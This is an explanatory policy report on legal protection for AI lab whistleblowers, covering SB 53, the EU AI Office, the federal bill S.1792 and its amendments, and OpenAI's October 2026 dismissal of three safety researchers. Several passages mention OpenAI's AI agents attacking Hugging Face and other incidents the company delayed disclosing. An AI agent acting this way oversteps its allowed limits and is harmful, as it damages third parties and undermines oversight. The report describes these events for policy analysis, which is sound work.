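The federal whistleblower bill may not cover reports to CAISI. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, describes the bill's recipients of reports outside the company as Congress or a regulator, and CAISI is not a regulator in the usual sense.

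A Californian who reports to a foreign institute is in a worse position. The British institute tests American models before release, so a lab employee in San Francisco may well know people there. SB 53 does not protect a report to that institute about a catastrophic risk, because the institute is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority. Section 1102.5 does not state that a "government agency" must be American, but it covers only reports about breaches of local, state or federal law. A court could decide either way, so staff would be unwise to assume they are protected.

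### The EU AI Office

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and can ask companies for information and for access to evaluate their models. In November 2025 it opened an online channel for reporting breaches of the Act. People who use it can stay anonymous, and a secure inbox lets them answer the office's questions and follow the progress of their report.

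The channel opened before the legal protection took effect. According to Kodama and Chen, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable protection for reporting breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. This protection comes from the EU Whistleblower Directive, which article 87 of the Act extends to such reports. The Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules on the most capable models in the same month.

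A researcher with a Californian contract can also use the channel, but the Directive would probably not protect them. Section 1102.5 would not protect them either, unless the reported conduct also broke an American law, such as SB 53.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have made a broader promise by signing the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit not to retaliate against anyone who learns of a systemic risk through work for the company and reports it to a competent authority on reasonable grounds. The risk need not involve a breach of law, and the commitment seems to cover contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. But the companies made this commitment to the Commission, so it is doubtful that a dismissed contractor in California could sue to enforce it.

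### Response times

The Directive also requires the recipient to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators. It is less clear how far these deadlines apply to the AI Office, because EU directives bind member states and the Office is an EU body. SB 53 sets no such deadlines for the Attorney General.

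Ganz and Koch want similar limits in AI laws because they consider the belief that nobody will act the primary deterrent to whistleblowing. The best available figures suggest that it is one of three deterrents of similar weight. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined a random sample of well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. Where the evidence was clear enough to judge, doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent for 12 of 17 people, fear of retaliation for 13 of 18, and social costs for 14 of 21. Protection from retaliation addresses only the second of these. All 30 people reported in the end, so the sample cannot show what stopped those who stayed silent.

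Three months is also slow for AI. The Code of Practice recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days (about four weeks) with a model before its release. If a tester reported a danger on the first day, the company could release the model about two months before the feedback was due. A body that receives reports about unreleased models would need a faster procedure for urgent reports.

### Skill, independence and power

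Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving reports needs information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They were writing about reports from companies, but these requirements apply equally well to reports from staff.

Britain's AI Security Institute appears well equipped to assess reports from lab staff. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding, and access to leading models before release. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Someone who has tested a model's safeguards can usually tell faster than a hotline operator in a general law office whether a report about those safeguards is alarming or routine.

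An institute could probably handle the workload, too. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift its tips. It received about 25,000 in the 2024 financial year, or at least 500 per person. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* budgeted for 15 staff and 100 to 1,000 reports a year, or at most 67 per person, at a cost of about $8 million.

The obvious weakness of both institutes is that they lack the legal authority to make a company hand over evidence, such as emails showing who cancelled a safety test. Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives AI reports to have technical expertise or ready access to it, and they consider it equally important that some agency has the power to act.

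Independence is the harder problem. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* counted the American institute's non-regulatory status as an advantage, because companies might worry less about sharing information with it. But that friendly relationship with companies gives employees a reason to hesitate before reporting to it. The British institute depends on close collaboration with developers for early access to their models. If its staff passed a whistleblower's report to an enforcement agency, the company might share less next time, so officials could be tempted to settle the matter informally. This objection is an inference from the institute's incentives, as no documented case shows it happening. It applies at least as strongly to CAISI. In 2025, the Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing.

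The institute's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They can assess a report well, but they may also recognise who wrote it or know the people accused in it. An institute that took staff reports would need a separate unit to handle them, with rules about former employers.

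Ministers can also redirect an institute easily. In a letter to a select committee chair, published by the UK Parliament (2025), the technology secretary said the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute to reflect its focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That remit still covers most of what worried the Right to Warn signatories, but a minister could narrow it again by announcement. Regulators also answer to politicians, but changing their statutory duties normally takes another statute.

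### A regulator that consults an institute

These weaknesses matter less if a regulator receives staff reports and an institute only assesses them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom convened, suggested considering existing regulatory authority for AI whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch accept "ready access" to expertise as a substitute for having it in-house. Neither work proposes this exact division of labour, but it is consistent with both.

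California could try it without a new law, because SB 53 already lets the Attorney General share covered employees' reports with the federal government. If the tester in the bioweapon example reports to the Attorney General, the tester is protected from that moment, whether or not CAISI is a "federal authority". The office could then remove the tester's name and anything else that might identify them, and ask CAISI whether the claim is correct. If CAISI already has access to the model, it can repeat the test without telling the company that anyone has complained.

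Having the regulator consult the institute works for claims about what a model can do, but works badly for claims about what managers did, since no test of a model can show that somebody skipped a required review. For those claims, the regulator has to obtain documents and interview people, and the institute can only advise on whether the omission was serious. Consultation also means more people see the report, so the institute would need to be under the same duty of confidentiality as the regulator.

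In the EU, the AI Office can receive a report, evaluate the model and enforce the AI Act itself, so it doesn't need to hand the report to another body. Britain has an institute that could assess reports, but no regulator for frontier models that it could pass them to. Campaigners are pressing for one, for example in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. In the meantime, ministers could list the institute as a prescribed person, which would protect the person who made the report, but the institute would have to persuade the company or ministers to act on it.

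## Federal bills and the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), numbered S.1792, would protect lab staff in every state. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced it in May 2025. The bill would cover more people and more kinds of danger than California law does. Like California law, it would protect reports to officials or inside the company, but not to private groups or the press. That limit drew wide attention in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information.

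### What S.1792 would protect

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever the size of the models their company trains. They could report any of these:

- A breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI.
- A failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
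- A security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

SB 53 does not protect the report that an escaped model might kill 40 people, but that report would have a good chance of protection under this bill, because the bill sets no minimum number of deaths and covers the salesperson and the contractor as well as the researcher. Each of them would need to reasonably believe that the company had not responded appropriately, however, so a report made while managers were still investigating might not be protected.

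In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments from AIWI and another non-profit, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write that a whistleblower would have to establish both a "substantial and specific danger" and the inadequacy of the company's response. They say no earlier federal whistleblower law contains the second condition. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the statute that protects federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for three decades, but nobody knows what counts as an "appropriate" response. Gitau and colleagues expect companies to point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the report was therefore unprotected.

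This slightly overstates the burden, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But testers often cannot see what managers did with a bad result, so it is hard for them to form any belief about the response. The condition does have a purpose, because labs find dangerous behaviour in tests all the time and officials have little to do if the company is already fixing the problem. Still, officials could set such reports aside themselves, without making the reporter's job depend on whether the company is fixing the problem.

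Under the bill, staff could report to the US Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also report internally to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The bill does not create an office to receive reports. The Institute for Law & AI had recommended a hotline or a designated office, partly because a single secure channel might reduce companies' worries about trade secrets.

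Under the bill, someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal court and a jury if the department did not decide it within 180 days. The burden of proof comes from a law for airline workers and is the same as under SB 53. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the employer has to justify it.

A case from January 2026 shows why the burden of proof matters. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denies the discrimination. An outsider cannot tell who is right, and without a rule like this one the employee would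 have to prove the company's motive. The rule would help her only if her objections concerned something the law lets staff report.

An employee who won a case under the bill would get their job back, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, so a clause like those in OpenAI's old exit agreements could not stop someone from claiming the bill's protection. A company also could not force the employee into private arbitration first.

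### The July 2026 amendments

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill, but they propose several changes. One would protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law, and would add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients. They propose this because states are writing AI rules faster than Congress. For example, managers who skip a test that the company's published framework requires break SB 53 but perhaps no federal law. California already protects employees who report this, but a contractor would have to rely on the federal bill and argue that the company had also failed to deal with a danger.

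The bill leaves a larger gap in protection for outside evaluators. Labs often let these organisations test a model before release, sometimes through an unpaid partnership. An evaluator's researchers may discover that a lab reported only its favourable results, but they do not work for the lab. As drafted, the bill seems to stop an evaluator from dismissing its own researcher for telling the government, because it does not require the wrongdoing to be the employer's. But it would not stop the lab from cutting off the researcher's access or pressing the evaluator to reassign the researcher. The proposed amendment would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and would extend the ban on retaliation to companies that can influence that person's work.

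Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that Congress should settle this in the text. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that act, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress had to amend the law in 2010.

The amendments on equity and visas concern what an employee stands to lose. Median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported figures, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Courts disagree about whether lost pay includes unvested shares, so "double back pay" might leave out about half of what a researcher lost. The equity amendment would expressly include equity in back pay.

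For staff on work visas, dismissal can also mean losing the right to live in the United States. Gitau and colleagues would treat the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation if the company did it because of a report. Employees who made a credible case could stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint was pending, because a final ruling would be little use to someone who had already had to leave the country.

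They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. A company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold could be fined up to $5 million, compared with California's maximum of $10,000 for retaliation. They would also forbid companies from writing contracts that discourage protected reports. S.1792 makes such terms unenforceable, but an employee who reads the contract without consulting a lawyer may still believe them.

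### The defence bill and state protections

In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress treats that bill as essential, so Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S.1792 already covers them, so the amendment's main advantage was being attached to the defence bill.

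The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues rate S.1792 as the strongest of the three. A broad federal AI act could also pre-empt, or override, state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte co-introduced the House version of S.1792, but Bullock and Arnold note that he was also the driving force behind a 2025 attempt to pre-empt state AI laws. A coalition of whistleblower groups wrote in December 2025 to support S.1792 and oppose federal pre-emption.

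S.1792 has no clause that overrides state law, so California's protections would continue alongside it. A broader act could weaken them without mentioning whistleblowers. If Congress overrode SB 53 but left California's general employment law in place, Section 1102.5 would still protect reports of a breach of law, but a company would no longer break the law by ignoring its own safety framework. The salesperson who reported the skipped test would then lose protection, unless federal law imposed a similar duty.

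This risk had receded by December 2026. In July, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that sponsors had drawn the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on audits and transparency, from the Great American AI Act. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a revised FRONTIER Act as one of three serious frontier AI bills, along with the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. None of them would override stronger state laws.

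All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Staff could then report a danger that breaks no law to officials with the power to act on it, which S.1792 alone would not ensure. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

S.1792 itself has made little visible progress. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill-tracking page, still listed it as being in a Senate committee in July 2026. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. In early December, it was unclear whether the final defence act would include the amendment.

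### OpenAI and the three researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

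OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not explain what each person had done. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

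The researchers dispute this account. In an open letter to three bodies that oversee safety at the company, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and had not leaked to the press. They warned that colleagues could no longer tell what conduct might get them dismissed. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details.
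- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

These accounts do not necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because Korbak could have been doing his job by talking to METR and still have told it something he was not authorised to share. But OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the matter, and the researchers' claim that the rules were unclear is hard to assess without seeing the rules.

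Representative Greg Casar wrote that it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", and said he would demand an explanation from the company. In a statement that Nolan reproduces, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI declined to judge the dismissals without knowing what the three had shared and with whom. He said California law protects reports to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not reports to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that would protect disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation.

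METR is a private non-profit, so Bullock's point applies to it even though OpenAI had invited it in. There is also no public evidence that any of the three was reporting a breach of law or a catastrophic risk, and without one of those, even a report to the Attorney General would not have been protected. If one of them had also told a manager about a breach of law, and that report contributed to the dismissal, the employee could sue even though the conversations with METR were not protected.

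The table compares the recipients available to a Californian lab employee who has something reportable under the law in question.

| Recipient | California law | S.1792 | S.1792 with the July amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| California Attorney General | Protected | Probably protected, as a law enforcement agency | Protected |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | Protected | Protected |
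| The company's outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Probably only as a last resort |
| Newspaper | Not protected | Not protected | Only as a last resort |

### Disclosure to evaluators, the press and the public

Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. He and Arnold had earlier called it sensible for S.1792 to exclude the media and watchdog groups, partly to protect trade secrets. Security is also a concern, because details of a lab's infrastructure could help someone steal its models, and a small non-profit or a newspaper may be easier to hack than a government office.

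Gitau and colleagues accept that staff should normally go to the company or to officials first. They would protect public disclosure in only three situations: an earlier report has led to no adequate action within a reasonable period, the employee reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious, or the employee reasonably believes the other channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. They concede that this rule would be new in the United States, although other countries have similar ones, such as Britain's for disclosures to third parties. They argue that without it, an employee whose report officials ignore must either stay silent or give up all protection.

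OpenAI's handling of its agents' attacks gives some support to this view. The opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. These delays show that the public cannot rely on companies to come forward. They are weaker evidence that staff need protection for going to the press, since an employee might have told the Attorney General instead. The stronger argument for protecting disclosure to the press as a last resort is that officials may also do nothing, as when California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face attack did not require a report.

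The proposed exception is still too loose in two places. It does not define how long a "reasonable period" is, so an employee might learn only in court that they had gone public too soon. It excludes classified information, but a lab's unclassified test results may explain how to make a pathogen. Congress could protect public warnings that a danger exists without protecting the publication of details that would help someone cause it.

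Telling an evaluator in confidence is much less risky than telling a newspaper, especially if the company chose the evaluator and can require it to keep secrets. Congress could protect employees who give such an evaluator evidence of a danger or a breach, without protecting leaks to anyone else. The July amendments would protect evaluators who make reports, but would not specifically protect employees who report to evaluators.

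### The White House accord and later inquiries

This gap matters more as the federal government encourages labs to bring in outsiders. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which does not make it legally binding. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

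Koch argues that under a voluntary system a company shares only what it wants to. The accord could still be useful, because an auditor with good access may find problems that no employee would dare to report. But auditors depend on staff to tell them where to look. As more labs hire auditors, more employees will have jobs like Korbak's. Those who are more candid with an auditor than their managers want will have no clear legal protection.

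In the week of the dismissals, Attorney General Bonta of California issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models. A subpoena can compel a company to produce evidence, which METR could not do. The inquiry also gives staff an office to report to that is already investigating the subject. An OpenAI employee who gave Bonta's office evidence of a breach of law would have protection that they would lack if they gave it to METR. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

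Neither inquiry is known to cover the dismissals themselves. None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI by early December, so no court has yet examined the company's reasons.
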